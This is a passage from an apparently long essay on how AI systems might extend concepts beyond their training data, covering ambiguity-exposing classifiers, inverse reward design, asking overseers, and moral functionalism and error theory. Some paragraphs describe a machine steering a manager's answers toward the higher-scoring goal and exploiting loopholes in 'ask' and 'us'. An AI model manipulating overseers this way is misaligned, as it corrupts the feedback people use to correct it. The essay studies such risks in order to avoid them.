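Adding more heads doesn't solve the problem, because there are far too many possible rules to cover them all. Even 20 unlabelled pictures can be given two labels in more than a million ways. Requiring every pair of heads to disagree on at least half of the pictures doesn't help much either. If there are only two pictures and both show cows, three heads could output "cow, camel", "camel, cow" and "camel, camel". Each pair of heads disagrees on at least one picture, but no head does better than guessing. Benoit and colleagues proved that this can happen with any number of pictures,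 using nearly twice as many heads as pictures.

In their experiments, going from two heads to five made almost no difference, and DivDis got worse with 64. However, Lee and colleagues got better results with four heads than with two on the grids of four pictures, which had four features to find. Extra heads may therefore help if designers already know roughly how many candidates to expect. They can also require a lot more computation. *Scalable Ensemble Diversification for OOD Generalization and Detection* (Rubinstein, Scimeca and colleagues, 2024) describes training models to disagree as computationally demanding, though DivDis reduces the computation by sharing most of the network between heads.

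If the intended concept isn't among the heads, no amount of labelling will recover it. Suppose a person labels 16 disputed pictures, and one head gets nine right while the other gets seven. DivDis returns the head with nine, although it did barely better than chance.

### Candidates without a pass mark

DivDis and ACE therefore produce candidates from data, one of Lewis's tasks that earlier methods largely left to people. The candidates sometimes match concepts that people recognize. In HappyFaces, for example, nobody has to specify words and smiles as concepts in advance.

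The labelled examples define the role, and a head's error on them measures how closely it fills that role. This error is little help in choosing between heads, because training makes all of them fit the examples almost perfectly. The choice instead depends on labels for the disputed pictures, which come from a person who already knows the concept. The method has no threshold for rejecting a head that is only the best of a bad set, though engineers could easily add one, such as 14 correct answers out of 16.

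Lewis checks for a tie between candidates at the end of the search, whereas DivDis assumes from the start that several rules fit the labels and tries to find them. If only one rule can fit, DivDis won't produce a useful variety of heads. If it produces two heads that disagree, someone still has to check that they disagree about the concept and not about something incidental, such as whether the photo was taken outdoors.

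The **other vocabulary** stays fixed. A picture is a grid of coloured dots both before and after the misleading feature separates from the concept, and the only possible answers are still "happy" and "sad". The algorithms therefore handle new cases, such as a wolf on grass, but not a change in an agent's theory of physics. A person can settle nearly all of these cases by looking at a picture, because people already agree on concepts like "bird", "tank" and "coin".

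## Choosing when several extrapolations fit equally well

A person who already knows a concept can break a tie between two candidates by labelling a few pictures. But a machine may have to act before anyone labels them, and sometimes nobody knows which candidate is right. Lewis's original rule doesn't help, because under it a term with tied candidates names nothing. Speakers can stop using such a term, but a machine whose goal contains it still has to do something, since even switching itself off has consequences.

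Suppose a factory machine learned its goal from examples of red cubes, which don't show whether its makers wanted red objects or cubes. Each candidate goal, "red" and "cube", gives 1 point for every object that matches it. The machine has time to make one batch: ten red eggs, ten blue cubes or four red cubes. The eggs score 10 under "red" and 0 under "cube", or (10, 0) for short. The blue cubes score (0, 10) and the red cubes (4, 4).

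### Referring to both candidates

Lewis was uneasy about saying that a term refers to nothing when several candidates fit it equally well. In *How to Define Theoretical Terms*, he wrote that both this and choosing a candidate arbitrarily concede too much to the view that a theory is merely a device for calculation.

Lewis (1984), in *Putnam's Paradox*, accepted instead that a tied term "refers equally to both candidates". He called this indeterminacy moderate because the rival interpretations have much in common. His example was the Newtonian word "mass", which he took from Hartry Field's *Theory change and the indeterminacy of reference* (1973).

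Field calls this idea *partial reference*. As the Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reference* (1998) summarizes it, the Newtonians' word "mass" partially referred to rest mass and partially to relativistic mass, and didn't determinately refer to either. As on Bedard's view of ties, a sentence containing the word is true if it is true on both readings and false if it is false on both. So "the total mass of an isolated system stays constant" is true, and "the total mass disappears when an electron and a positron turn into photons" is false. But "all observers in uniform motion agree on a body's mass" is neither, because it holds for rest mass and fails for relativistic mass.

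We can treat the machine's goal in the same way, though Field wasn't writing about machines. One batch is then better than another if it scores higher under both candidates. Four red cubes are better than three, but none of the three batches on offer beats another under both "red" and "cube". Partial reference therefore rules out batches that score lower under both candidates, but it doesn't settle which of these three to make. Unlike a historian of physics, who can leave the matter unsettled, the machine still has to make a batch.

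The indeterminacy also has substantial effects here. "Red" and "cube" apply to exactly the same objects in the training batch. The machine can make more objects by departing from what it saw in training, but each of those objects is either red or a cube, not both.

### Averaging and the worst case

The table compares the batches under two rules for choosing between them. The last row is for a machine that first takes a penalty of *c* to ask which goal its makers meant.

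| What the machine does | Score under "red" | Score under "cube" | Average | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Makes ten red eggs | 10 | 0 | 5 | 0 |
| Makes ten blue cubes | 0 | 10 | 5 | 0 |
| Makes four red cubes | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Asks, then makes ten of the right kind | 10 − *c* | 10 − *c* | 10 − *c* | 10 − *c* |

If the machine can't ask and treats the candidates as equally probable, it gets the highest average score across them by making either ten red eggs or ten blue cubes. Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues (2017) point out in *Inverse Reward Design* that maximizing the average of the candidates is equivalent to planning with their mean. The machine behaves exactly as if its makers had asked for half the number of red objects plus half the number of cubes, which nobody wanted. Its uncertainty has no further effect on what it does.

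They choose instead to maximize the worst case, which in the factory means making four red cubes. In their own example, an engineer called Alice writes a reward function for a robot that has to reach a target quickly and keep off the grass. Her training maps contain only grass, dirt and targets, and she forgets that lava might exist. A robot that takes her reward function literally may drive straight into it. Their robot treats the function as evidence about what Alice had in mind:

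P(written function | true function) ∝ exp(β × V)

∝ means "is proportional to", V is the average true value of the behaviour that the written function produces on the training maps, and β measures how good a designer Alice is. Functions that reward lava, penalize it or ignore it all give the same V, because the training maps have no lava. The robot can't tell which of them Alice intended, so it keeps them all as candidates. It then scores each route by its lowest score under any of the candidates it has sampled, and picks the route with the highest result, which goes around the lava.

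In simulations, this robot drove into lava less often than one that took the reward function literally, even when it had no lava detector and saw the terrain only as a list of 50 numbers. Both robots did worse when the reward function relied on a classifier that could recognize only dirt, grass and targets. The literal robot did worse because the classifier sometimes mistook lava for a target. The cautious robot had to infer its candidates from behaviour planned on terrain that the classifier had already sorted, which made it harder to discover what was uncertain. In one test, which closely resembled the factory example, two sensors agreed throughout training, but then one classed lava as grass and the other classed it as a target. The cautious robot went to the place that both sensors identified as a target.

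The worst-case rule favours red cubes because every candidate has to fit the training data, which were about red cubes. Adding another candidate that fits doesn't lower their score if it treats new red cubes like the old ones. But a candidate like "grue", which values red cubes only if the machine made them before today, would reduce the worst-case score of new red cubes to zero. Because a single far-fetched candidate can do this, the rule depends on someone having already excluded the unnatural ones.

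The true goal also has to be among the candidates, or close to one of them. *Active Inverse Reward Design* (2018) assumes only that the designer can start with probabilities for the candidates and update them, at least approximately. This makes the method very general, but it doesn't help anyone think of the right candidates.

### What the worst-case rule depends on

Rewards have no natural zero, and the result of the worst-case rule depends on where we put it. The scores above are relative to making nothing. The next table gives each batch's worst case when we measure its scores relative to something else.

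| Batch | Relative to making nothing | Relative to ten red eggs | Relative to ten blue cubes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten red eggs | 0 | 0 | −10 |
| Ten blue cubes | 0 | −10 | 0 |
| Four red cubes | 4 | −6 | −6 |

For example, four red cubes score (−6, 4) relative to ten red eggs, so their worst case is −6. Whichever ten-object batch we use as the reference becomes the best choice, even though the objects haven't changed. Averages don't have this problem, because changing the reference moves all of them by the same amount.

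Hadfield-Menell and colleagues consider several reference points for comparing routes. If the robot compares every route with staying where it is, it tends to stay put when it is very uncertain. If it compares them with its typical behaviour in training, it tends to behave similarly. The second worked best in their tests, they think because the test maps were similar to the training maps. They expect the right choice to depend on the situation.

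The result also depends on whether we take the worst case for each object or for the whole batch. Suppose the machine can make a mixed batch of five red eggs and five blue cubes. The batch scores (5, 5), so its worst case is 5, which is better than four red cubes. But each object in it scores 0 under one of the candidates, so the batch scores 0 if we take the worst case for each object and add up the results.

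Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found that the equivalent of the object-by-object rule was much more reliable for their robot than using a single worst case for the whole route. They think this is because the robot considers only a limited sample of candidates. Under the object-by-object rule, the robot avoids lava if any candidate in the sample penalizes it. Using a single worst case requires one candidate that is right about every type of terrain.

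More seriously, the rule ignores probabilities. If the machine assigned a 90 per cent probability to its makers having meant "red", ten red eggs would be worth 9 on average, but under the worst-case rule it would still make four red cubes. The rule also makes a robot avoid good things that are unfamiliar. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues admit that their robot would avoid a giant pot of gold for the same reason it avoids lava.

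*Risk-averse Batch Active Inverse Reward Design* (2023) describes the aim differently, as choosing actions whose reward varies little between candidates. This can't be the whole rule, because a machine that makes nothing would satisfy it by scoring 0 under every candidate.

### Caution that grows with the conflict

Many cautious designs have a setting for how cautious the AI should be but come with little guidance on how to choose it. Armstrong proposes basing the degree of caution on how badly the reward function has splintered, so that an AI becomes conservative when its training reward has several natural continuations that conflict, and very conservative when they conflict a lot. He regards this as very close to inverse reward design. The difference is mainly in emphasis, since he thinks of the reward as known and the features it refers to as uncertain.

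Armstrong doesn't give a formula, but a simple one would be

(1 − *s*) × average + *s* × worst case

where *s* rises from 0 to 1 as the splintering gets worse. Ten red eggs are then worth 5 × (1 − *s*), while four red cubes are always worth 4, so the machine switches to red cubes once *s* exceeds 0.2. In ordinary conditions it would lose little by being cautious, and it would still have a reason to pick up a pot of gold if the candidates mostly agreed about gold. Someone would have to decide how quickly *s* should rise.

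Armstrong suggests something similar for broad prohibitions such as "avoid slavery". These would apply loosely in a familiar world and more strictly as the world diverged from the training environment, until the AI had to respect nearly every natural reading of "slavery" at once. Avoiding situations where the readings conflict can also be safer. He points out that we don't need to work out the morality of keeping a race of willing slaves if we never create one.

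### Asking first

A machine that asks which goal its makers meant, and gets the right answer, can make ten objects of the right kind. Asking is therefore better than averaging if its drawbacks, including delay and the use of the person's time, subtract less than 5 from the value of the result, and better than the worst-case rule if they subtract less than 6.

If a search for diamond finds several matches, Arbital also recommends that the AI ask its programmers rather than optimize a probabilistic mixture of the matches, especially if they call for different strategies. In the factory example, a machine that could make ten red cubes as easily as ten red eggs would have no reason to ask, because it could fully satisfy both candidates.

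Armstrong's measure of conflict helps show how useful it is to ask which candidate is right. If we give each candidate a weight of one half, their weighted total value is 10 when the machine can follow the best policy for each, and 5 under the best single policy. A machine that would otherwise average the candidates should therefore give up at most 5 units of value to get the answer.

The machine can accept a much larger loss from asking a question if the answer will be useful again. If it is likely to make 1,000 similar batches, one reliable answer that covers them all is worth up to 5,000. Armstrong notes that a rigorous method would account for future splinterings as well as the present one. Unreliable answers are worth less. If people answer wrongly one time in ten, asking yields an average of 9 before subtracting the loss from asking, so it beats averaging only if that loss is less than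 4.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also expect follow-up questions to the designer to be an essential part of the solution. But all these calculations assume that the designer has an answer.

### Unstated and unformed preferences

Armstrong distinguishes real preferences that people haven't expressed in enough detail from preferences that are themselves undefined. If the factory's manager needs red objects for a window display and forgot to say so, her preference is unstated, and the AI can learn it by asking her. But if she has never imagined a red egg, and nothing about her plans or habits favours either reading, her preference is undefined. In such cases, Armstrong thinks the AI needs some way to resolve the ambiguity in addition to feedback.

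She would probably still answer if the machine asked, but she might agree just as readily to "Should I count the red ones?" as to "Should I count the cubes?" Her answer would then create the preference it seemed to report. One way to detect this is to ask her the question in several forms, or ask different people the questions in different orders, and see whether the answers stay the same.

Suppose the machine could make 20 blue cubes in the time it takes to make ten red eggs. It would score twice as much if the manager said "cubes", so it would have a reason to ask in a way that made that answer more likely. Arbital's list of research goals includes a safeguard, which is to make the agent treat the boundaries of its categories as a historical fact that its future actions can't influence. This works if the manager had a preference but hadn't stated it, because what she wanted was settled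 before the machine asked, but if she hadn't yet formed a preference, there is no such fact. Her company could instead decide in advance how the machine must word its questions and whom it must ask.

Philosophers have found unformed meanings in everyday words too. Stephen Stich and two colleagues argued in 1990 that if the brain contains no states with a certain causal structure, there are no such things as beliefs. Stich later decided there was no fact of the matter about whether this followed. Papineau agrees that the question has no determinate answer, though for somewhat different reasons. Asking more English speakers wouldn't settle the question, because "belief" never had a meaning precise enough to settle it.

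As an example, Armstrong imagines Homer programming an AI to increase people's honour. Homer's contemporaries would have felt that honour was one definite thing, but it has since split into reputation, chastity, a right to precedence, personal integrity, vengeance and several other things. Armstrong asks how we would have advised Homer to extend the concept as it splintered. We can't just tell him to use our concepts, because those will splinter too.

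Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher at the AI company Anthropic, considers what an AI should do when a concept has no objectively correct extension. His example is whether it is morally acceptable to use pigs in medical experiments. Our moral practices may not determine a single answer, but we still care how an AI extends them. We may want it to extend them as we would, even if our way is complicated, depends on accidents of human psychology and we couldn't describe it. He therefore wants AIs to do "human-like" philosophy, which may be more like absorbing a culture than learning mathematics.

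Carlsmith suspects that this also applies to concepts when our scientific picture of the world changes. There may be no true answer about whether an old concept still applies, only our disposition to keep using it or give it up. Papineau similarly suspects that theorists kept "electricity" and dropped "caloric" partly because of how they felt about the traditions behind those words.

People may extend the same concept differently, even after careful reflection. Carlsmith accepts this and compares it to the familiar question of whose values an AI should serve. We may also be unable to tell whether two people started with different concepts or extended the same one by different methods.

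Carlsmith doesn't think every such question is important. If we value life and then find a self-replicating pattern in a computer program, whatever makes us doubt that it is alive probably also makes it matter less to us. This is plausible for the pattern but less so for chimpanzees. Their lack of recursive language makes them doubtful cases of persons, but it doesn't obviously make their pain matter less. Carlsmith adds that an AI that *maximizes* something is more likely to seek out doubtful cases. The factory machine, for example, makes red eggs only because it can produce more of them.

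Carlsmith expects well-behaved AIs to be able to ask people about many questions that aren't urgent. Manipulation is an exception, because an AI that is much better than people at predicting their reactions might have to extend the concept to cases people can't understand. People could hardly judge the AI's answer if they couldn't tell whether it was manipulating them. Carlsmith considers this problem more urgent than many other philosophical questions, because people will probably rely on advanced AIs while they work on those questions.

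### Whom to ask

Asking people which extrapolation to use depends on other concepts. In an Arbital example, an AI's goal includes consulting its programmers if it is unsure how to reinterpret something. The goal describes programmers as things made of carbon atoms, but the AI now finds only quantum fields. It therefore has to identify the programmers before it can ask them what "programmer" means.

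The AI's makers could define the answer in terms of the AI's own inputs, such as the text that arrives from a particular keyboard. This definition would still work after any change in physics, but the AI could then produce the text on its own, just as AIXI could show its webcam pictures of diamonds. A broader definition would let people use a new keyboard, but it would bring back the problem of identifying those people. Arbital suggests describing programmers by their role, as the agents that caused the AI's code. That covers the people who wrote the code, and perhaps those who paid for it and any other AI that helped.

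Christiano's reply, that the AI could relearn what a programmer is, seems right for the discovery of quantum fields, since people recognized their colleagues just as easily afterward. It helps less when the ambiguity is about which person a term refers to, rather than what people are made of. Suppose the factory's manager is replaced. Throughout training, the person who set up the machine was also in charge, so "the manager" could have meant either that particular person or whoever was in charge.

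If both managers answer "red", the machine doesn't need to determine which of them it should have asked, just as Y is Peacock whichever trio the detective meant. If they disagree, asking them who the manager is may not help, because each might claim to be the manager.

Carlsmith reports a more general version of this worry from Yudkowsky. If we told a powerful AI to ask us whether each object was a paperclip, it would look for boundary cases of "ask", "us" and "say yes". Carlsmith replies that these concepts only have to withstand as much pressure as a particular AI will actually put on them. A machine that asks once about each new kind of object and follows the answer puts little pressure on them. But if every question takes time or effort, the machine also gains from anything that counts as asking and takes less, such as putting the question to a simple simulation of the manager.

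## When the concept is "good" and the folk theory behind it is false

Asking people how to extend a concept works best if their beliefs about it are roughly true. Some philosophers think everyday beliefs about morality contain a serious mistake, such as the idea that moral demands bind everyone whatever they want. If they are right, the theory behind "good" is false, and the word refers only if something comes close enough to fitting that theory. "Good" would then be like "carbon atom" before the discovery of the nucleus, or perhaps like "phlogiston".

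### Moral functionalism

According to *moral functionalism*, moral words get their meanings from their roles in a theory that ordinary speakers share, known as folk morality. The philosophers Frank Jackson and Philip Pettit developed this view in the 1990s. Jackson and Pettit (2023), in *Moral Functionalism*, restate it and divide folk morality into three kinds of clause:

- **Input clauses** lead from facts described in non-moral words to moral verdicts, as in "Killing is typically wrong".
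- **Internal role clauses** connect moral terms with one another. Even people who deny that we must always do what is best would probably accept that doing what is best is always permissible.
- **Output clauses** connect moral beliefs with behaviour. People who believe they ought to stop eating meat tend to become vegetarians.

The definition of each moral term then follows Lewis's method. Let T(M₁, …, Mₙ) be the whole of folk morality, where the Ms are all its moral terms. If "rightness" is the *i*th of these terms, then

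*y* is right if and only if ∃x₁ … ∃xₙ [*y* has xᵢ and T(x₁, …, xₙ)]

To be right is therefore to have the property that fills the "rightness" place in folk morality. No moral words appear after "if and only if", because variables have replaced them all at once, as they replaced X, Y and Z in the detective's story.

Jackson and Pettit's simplest argument for this view is that it explains how people argue about ethics. Utilitarianism, for example, holds that we ought to do whatever produces the most happiness. Critics object that it would sometimes allow us to punish innocent people (an input clause), that it requires us to do what is best however much we have to give up (an internal role clause), and that nobody could live that way (an output clause). If utilitarians could answer every objection of these three kinds, they would have nothing left to prove. Moral functionalism explains why,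 because answering them would show that the theory makes true the clauses that give moral words their meaning.

Current folk morality contains inconsistencies, and nothing can fit an inconsistent theory. Jackson and Pettit therefore use *mature folk morality*, the theory people would arrive at after enough debate and critical reflection. Yablo, in *Red, Bitter, Best*, objects that future moralists might rely on bad analogies or give in to self-interest, and that nobody today intends to defer to whatever they happen to conclude. Only careful and reasonable reflection should count. But "reasonable" is itself an evaluative word, and if it is defined by the most reasonable development of our ideas about reasonableness, the definition is circular. In Lewis's terms, "reasonable" was supposed to belong to the old vocabulary, but it needs defining as well.

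### Imperfect candidates for the name

J. L. Mackie defended the best-known error theory of morality in 1977. Kalf (2018) explains in *Mackie's Conceptual Reform Moral Error Theory* that Mackie held that we talk as if our moral judgements sometimes correctly describe moral properties, although no such properties exist. Daly and Liggins (2010) list several of his arguments in *In Defence of Error Theory*: objective values would be utterly unlike everything else in the universe, it would be hard to explain how we know about them, and the best explanation of why societies have different moral codes doesn't assume that anyone knows about such values.

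In *Dispositional theories of value* (1989), Lewis defined a value as something we would be disposed to value under ideal conditions. On his account, to value something is to want to want it, so a smoker who wishes the craving would stop doesn't value cigarettes. Conditions are ideal when we imagine as fully as possible what the thing would be like.

Lewis conceded that values of this kind lack some of the authority that people attribute to morality, because they depend on our dispositions, which could have been different. If only something that perfectly deserves the name "value" can have it, then Mackie is right and there are no values. But if we speak more loosely and accept things that deserve the name imperfectly, there are plenty of values. Lewis thought the choice between these ways of speaking was mainly a matter of temperament. A person can switch between them depending on the context,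 but a designer has to choose one when specifying a machine's goal.

Jackson and Pettit prefer the looser way of speaking. They point out that Mackie argues in the first part of his book that nothing is right or wrong, then discusses in the second part how we ought to live. They suggest this makes sense if he assumed that something comes near enough to filling the moral roles. Kalf interprets Mackie as proposing to reform our moral concepts. Jackson and Pettit compare the case to the discovery that atoms can be split. Scientists could have concluded that atoms didn't exist, but they sensibly relaxed the requirement, so that an atom only had to be very hard to split.

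### Five platitudes about goodness

Much depends on the details. Suppose, for example, that folk morality contains only five platitudes about what is good, and we score each candidate by adding up the weights of the platitudes it satisfies.

| Platitude about what is good | Weight | Candidate A | Candidate B |
|---|---|---|---|
| It benefits people | 0.3 | Yes | No |
| It depends on natural facts | 0.2 | Yes | Yes |
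| It motivates whoever recognizes it | 0.2 | No | Yes |
| It binds people regardless of their desires | 0.2 | No | No |
| It survives reflection | 0.1 | Yes | Yes |
| **Total** | **1.0** | **0.6** | **0.5** |

Candidate A might be whatever raises people's well-being, since someone could recognize that a policy would do this and still not care. Candidate B might be something like Lewis's values, which are what people would want to want. These tend to motivate people but needn't benefit anyone, as when they value a remote glacier that nobody will ever visit.

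With these weights, A is nearer, and "good" refers to A if 0.6 is near enough. If we swap the weights of the first and third platitudes, so that motivation counts for 0.3 and benefit for 0.2, B leads by 0.6 to 0.5. Nothing about A or B has changed, and two people who disagreed about these weights could agree about every other fact. If the threshold is 0.7, "good" refers to neither candidate with either set of weights. If we treat the fourth platitude as essential, neither candidate is a near-realizer at any threshold, which is roughly Mackie's position.

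The wording of a platitude matters as much as its weight. In his contribution to a 1989 symposium with Lewis and Johnston, Michael Smith discusses an example from the philosopher Philippa Foot. We tell a man who wants to go home that he should catch the noon train, but we withdraw this advice if he stops wanting to go home. But if he is cruel, we still say that he behaved as he shouldn't, even if kindness would serve none of his desires. Foot points out that etiquette works like the second case. Someone who receives a letter written in the third person should reply in the third person, whether or not he wants to, but nobody thinks it irrational to break this rule.

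"Binds people regardless of their desires" could mean that the standard still applies to people who don't care about it, or that ignoring it is irrational. A and B arguably both satisfy the first, weaker reading, because whether something raises well-being, or would appeal to people in general on reflection, doesn't depend on what one cruel man wants today. On that reading, the totals for A and B rise to 0.8 and 0.7, so both now meet the 0.7 threshold that had excluded them.

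The third platitude also has a stronger and a weaker version. Smith claims only the weaker one, that people who judge an action desirable either have some motivation to do it or are irrational. The stronger version says that moral judgement always produces motivation, but someone who is exhausted or in despair may see what would be good and feel no inclination to do it.

### Williamson's objection

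Williamson (2001), in *Ethics, supervenience and Ramsey sentences*, criticized Jackson's use of Lewis's method for assuming that exactly one set of properties satisfies folk morality. If we weaken folk morality enough to guarantee that at least one set satisfies it, several sets may satisfy it.

In the example, with the original weights and the stronger reading of the fourth platitude, a threshold above 0.6 excludes both candidates, and a threshold of 0.5 or less admits both. Only the narrow range in between admits exactly one. Excluding both and admitting both have different results. Suppose a dam would supply a town with water but destroy the glacier. Building the dam has property A, and leaving the glacier alone has property B. Jackson and Pettit's formula requires only that some set of properties fill the roles, so if both sets count, building the dam and leaving the glacier alone are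 both good.

One reply is that "good" should refer to the nearest candidate instead of every candidate that passes. At a threshold of 0.5, A still scores higher than B. This answers the objection if the scores differ and the weights are reliable. But if benefit and motivation each have a weight of 0.25, both candidates score 0.55 and neither is nearest. Ranking also doesn't help if two candidates satisfy every clause.

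Another reply is that mature folk morality will be more demanding than today's version, so fewer things will satisfy it. Jackson hoped and believed that moral opinion would converge, and he took our willingness to argue as a sign that we expect it to. Yablo thinks this goes well beyond the evidence, since we might argue in the hope of finding a basis for agreement without expecting to find one every time.

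Jackson and Pettit now consider what follows if convergence fails. There might be several consistent theories that agree about a lot, but not enough to give moral words exactly the same meanings. Some moral disagreements would then be merely verbal, which they accept is a significant disadvantage. They also allow that there may be some indeterminacy about which ethical theory is true. This is the most direct answer to Williamson, although it concedes much of what he says.

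Robinson, in *Moral Functionalism, Ethical Quasi-Relativism, and the Canberra Plan*, thinks the concession is worse than it looks. Suppose one person believes assisted dying is always wrong because human life is sacred, and another believes it is often right because it reduces suffering. If they would end up with different mature moralities, they mean different things by "right", and they disagree no more than two people do when one finds Vegemite delicious and the other doesn't. Yet they do seem to disagree. And since nobody knows which mature morality they would end up with, nobody could tell which of today's moral disagreements are real.

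Jackson and Pettit reply that every account of moral language faces this problem, because it is always an empirical question whether two people mean the same thing by a word. This is a fair point, but the problem is less serious for some words than for others. Robinson contrasts moral words with "water". Two people can have very different ideas about water and still talk about the same thing, because the word names a single natural substance. He doubts that anything similar fixes the reference of moral words. If he is right, Kripke and Putnam's account doesn't offer an easy alternative to platitudes, because samples of good actions might have no shared underlying nature.

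Yablo would resist the idea that the search has to end. He thinks it is part of the role of "right" that something could fit our whole description of it and still not be right. We don't want to define the word so tightly that a moral dissident who disagrees with the definition is just misusing the word. This suggests that any candidate a machine uses for "good" should remain provisional. Provisional candidates would be hard to reconcile with a fixed reward function, but easier to reconcile with a design that lets people keep correcting the goal.

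### Platitudes without labelled examples

The algorithms that learn several extrapolations of a concept might well find both A and B. If every action labelled good both raised someone's well-being and appealed to people on reflection, two heads could fit the labels equally well but classify the dam differently. A person could then label some of the cases where the heads differ.

However, labelled cases correspond only to Jackson and Pettit's input clauses, and they test some of the five platitudes much better than others. They are good evidence about whether the things people call good benefit anyone. They can't distinguish candidates by the second platitude, because any fixed program that calculates its verdict from a natural description gives the same verdict whenever the description is the same. The third platitude concerns what people do after they recognize that something is good, which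 a label of "good" doesn't record. Nobody can yet label cases by what people would think after ideal reflection.

Suppose the labels test only whether an action benefits people. A then scores highest, even if we weight the platitudes so that B is the nearest realizer. The method performs its task correctly, but it scores the candidates on only one of the five platitudes.

The best reply comes from Robinson's discussion of how to construct a folk theory. People repeat many supposed truisms, such as bits of religion or popular philosophy, that have little effect on how they apply a word. What they call good can reveal more about their concept than what they say about goodness. If the claim that morality binds people regardless of their desires never changes their verdicts about what is good, a machine that learns from those verdicts loses very little by ignoring the claim.

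This is persuasive for slogans, but some of the platitudes affect how people use moral words. Foot's example shows that people still call the man cruel after they learn what he wanted. Designers could test for this without labelling new cases by describing the same cruel act twice, changing only what the person wanted, and penalizing a head that classified the two versions differently. Motivation is harder to test, but records of what people do after making moral judgements would provide some evidence. Jackson and Pettit describe children learning moral words in a similar way. Parents give them examples of good and bad actions, and also teach them how to reason with the words and what reactions to expect. A language model trained on a large body of human writing is exposed to all three kinds of clause, whereas a classifier like DivDis gets only the examples.

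### Confident verdicts that may be wrong

All of these methods are meant to preserve old verdicts, exactly or approximately. But moral progress has often meant rejecting verdicts that almost everyone was confident about, such as that slavery was acceptable. If the labels come from a society that keeps slaves, every head learns to classify slavery as acceptable in the familiar cases, and the heads differ only on new ones.

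An approximate refactoring can reject some labels to get a simpler rule. Armstrong's measure of fit, exp(−*d* − *c*), penalizes both departures from the old labels (*d*) and complexity (*c*). Suppose the rule "What benefits people is good, whoever they are" has a complexity of 1, while a rule with an exception for slaves matches every label but has a complexity of 8. If each rejected label adds 0.1 to *d*, the simpler rule scores higher when fewer than 70 labels approve of slavery.

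| Labels that approve of slavery | *d* + *c* for the simple rule | *d* + *c* for the rule with the exception | Better fit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 5 + 1 = 6 | 0 + 8 = 8 | The simple rule, by a factor of about 7 |
| 100 | 10 + 1 = 11 | 0 + 8 = 8 | The rule with the exception, by a factor of about 20 |

The moral question is the same in both rows. If a society had written twice as much in defence of slavery, its mistake would only have been harder to correct.

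Still, *reflective equilibrium*, a respectable philosophical method, makes a similar trade-off. We start with many beliefs and look for a theory that preserves as many as possible while being consistent, simple and good at explaining things. Daly and Liggins argue that the best balance may sacrifice a great many beliefs, including confident ones, and may even lead to an error theory. So a method can try to preserve old verdicts without treating them as unquestionable.

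The formula doesn't consider why people gave their verdicts. When utilitarians reject a common intuition, they usually try to explain it away, for example as a product of evolution. Daly and Liggins say that we should attribute false beliefs to people only if we can explain why they have them. Slave-owners profited from slavery, which is a good reason to give their verdicts less weight, however many they recorded. Designers could give less weight to labels from people with an interest in the answer, though they would have to decide which interests are suspect. Inverse reward design makes a small start by allowing for an engineer who forgot about lava, but a method for morality would also have to allow for engineers who were wrong about what to want.

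### When nothing deserves the name

At a threshold of 0.7 in the original table, the correct result is that "good" refers to neither candidate, but most of the methods would return A because they have no threshold.

Daly and Liggins suggest a test for arguments against error theory. Almost everyone should accept an error theory of astrology, so an argument against moral error theory proves too much if it would work equally well against an error theory of astrology. The test also works well for these methods. A method that always finds a referent would find some pattern for "favourable influence of Jupiter" if we trained it on a thousand horoscopes, so the fact that it finds one for "good" is little evidence that "good" refers to anything.

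Jackson and Pettit would reply that moral words are different because they are so useful in helping people who live together settle competing claims, and that it would be surprising if such words picked out nothing at all. Their usefulness is some evidence that they refer to something, but Daly and Liggins distinguish showing that a claim is true from showing that it is useful to accept. People still talk about sunrises, although they know that the Sun doesn't move around the Earth. Moral language could likewise help people cooperate even if nothing had all the authority that people attribute to morality.

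Even with a pass mark, it would be hard to decide what the machine should do when every candidate fails, because it can't insert "nothing" into its goal. Daly and Liggins explain that, in an error theory, every denial of a moral obligation is trivially true. If there is no such property as wrongness, a machine told "Never do anything wrong" can obey by doing anything. If there is no such property as permissibility either, a machine told "Do only what is permissible", which seemed to be an equivalent instruction, can't obey at all, even by switching itself off.

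This gives designers a good reason to let a machine continue with an imperfect candidate, as Lewis's looser way of speaking would allow, while reporting the poor fit to people. Daly and Liggins describe a similar option called *revolutionary fictionalism*, in which people stop believing moral claims but continue to use them. The alternative, *eliminativism*, is to abandon moral talk, as chemists abandoned talk of phlogiston. It seems that people should choose between these options, and a machine that lowered its threshold without telling them would be making the choice for them.

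Before reporting failure, the machine should also look for more candidates. For example, the property of both raising people's well-being and appealing to them on reflection arguably satisfies every platitude in the table except the fourth, so it scores 0.8. This property is a little contrived, and it would exclude easing the pain of someone others didn't want to help. A sixth platitude, that whatever relieves great suffering is good, would count against it. The machine could therefore wrongly report failure if it considers too few candidates, or wrongly report success if it tests them against too few platitudes.

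### Terms that need defining together

Jackson and Pettit replace all the moral terms at once because the internal role clauses connect them. The classifiers extrapolate one concept at a time, which could produce answers that don't fit together.

Suppose a machine learns "good", "permissible" and "obligatory" separately, and each word has one extrapolation based on well-being and another based on what people would want on reflection. Only two of the eight possible combinations use the same basis throughout. With ten moral terms, it would be two out of 1,024. If the machine uses well-being for "good" and reflective wants for "permissible", it may conclude that building a dam is the best option and also that it is forbidden. This violates the folk theory's clause that the best option is always permissible.

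This is probably the easiest shortfall to repair. Engineers could train one network to apply all the terms and penalize any combination of answers that breaks an internal role clause. The penalty wouldn't need labels, since "best but forbidden" is inconsistent whether or not the dam is best. De Blanc's algorithm already translates a whole model at once, and Armstrong's definitions also apply to whole models. The limitation is therefore in the classifiers people have built so far, and concept extrapolation doesn't require it.

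Joint training would still leave the machine with two consistent sets of extrapolations, one for well-being and one for reflective wants. It would also depend on clauses that people dispute. If the designers included "The best option is always obligatory", they would rule out the common view that some good actions go beyond duty.

### Extensions that are choices

Armstrong thinks extending a concept is sometimes a choice, with no correct answer to discover. His examples include honour, gender and happiness, which differ in how free the choice seems.

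Honour is the most convincing case. It has split into concepts such as integrity and reputation, each of which keeps part of what Homer's contemporaries believed about honour. An honest man with a terrible reputation would have puzzled them, and none of their platitudes clearly determines whether he has honour. A society that still uses the word for integrity and one that uses it for reputation each continue part of the old practice.

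Anatomy, upbringing, social role and sense of identity are all features of gender that usually go together, but people now often have to consider them separately. Which one matters may depend on the purpose. A doctor deciding whether to screen someone for prostate cancer needs to know about anatomy, while someone who wants to address a stranger politely needs to know how that person prefers to be addressed. The concept may not need a single successor, and a machine that used any one successor for everything would be wrong for some purposes.

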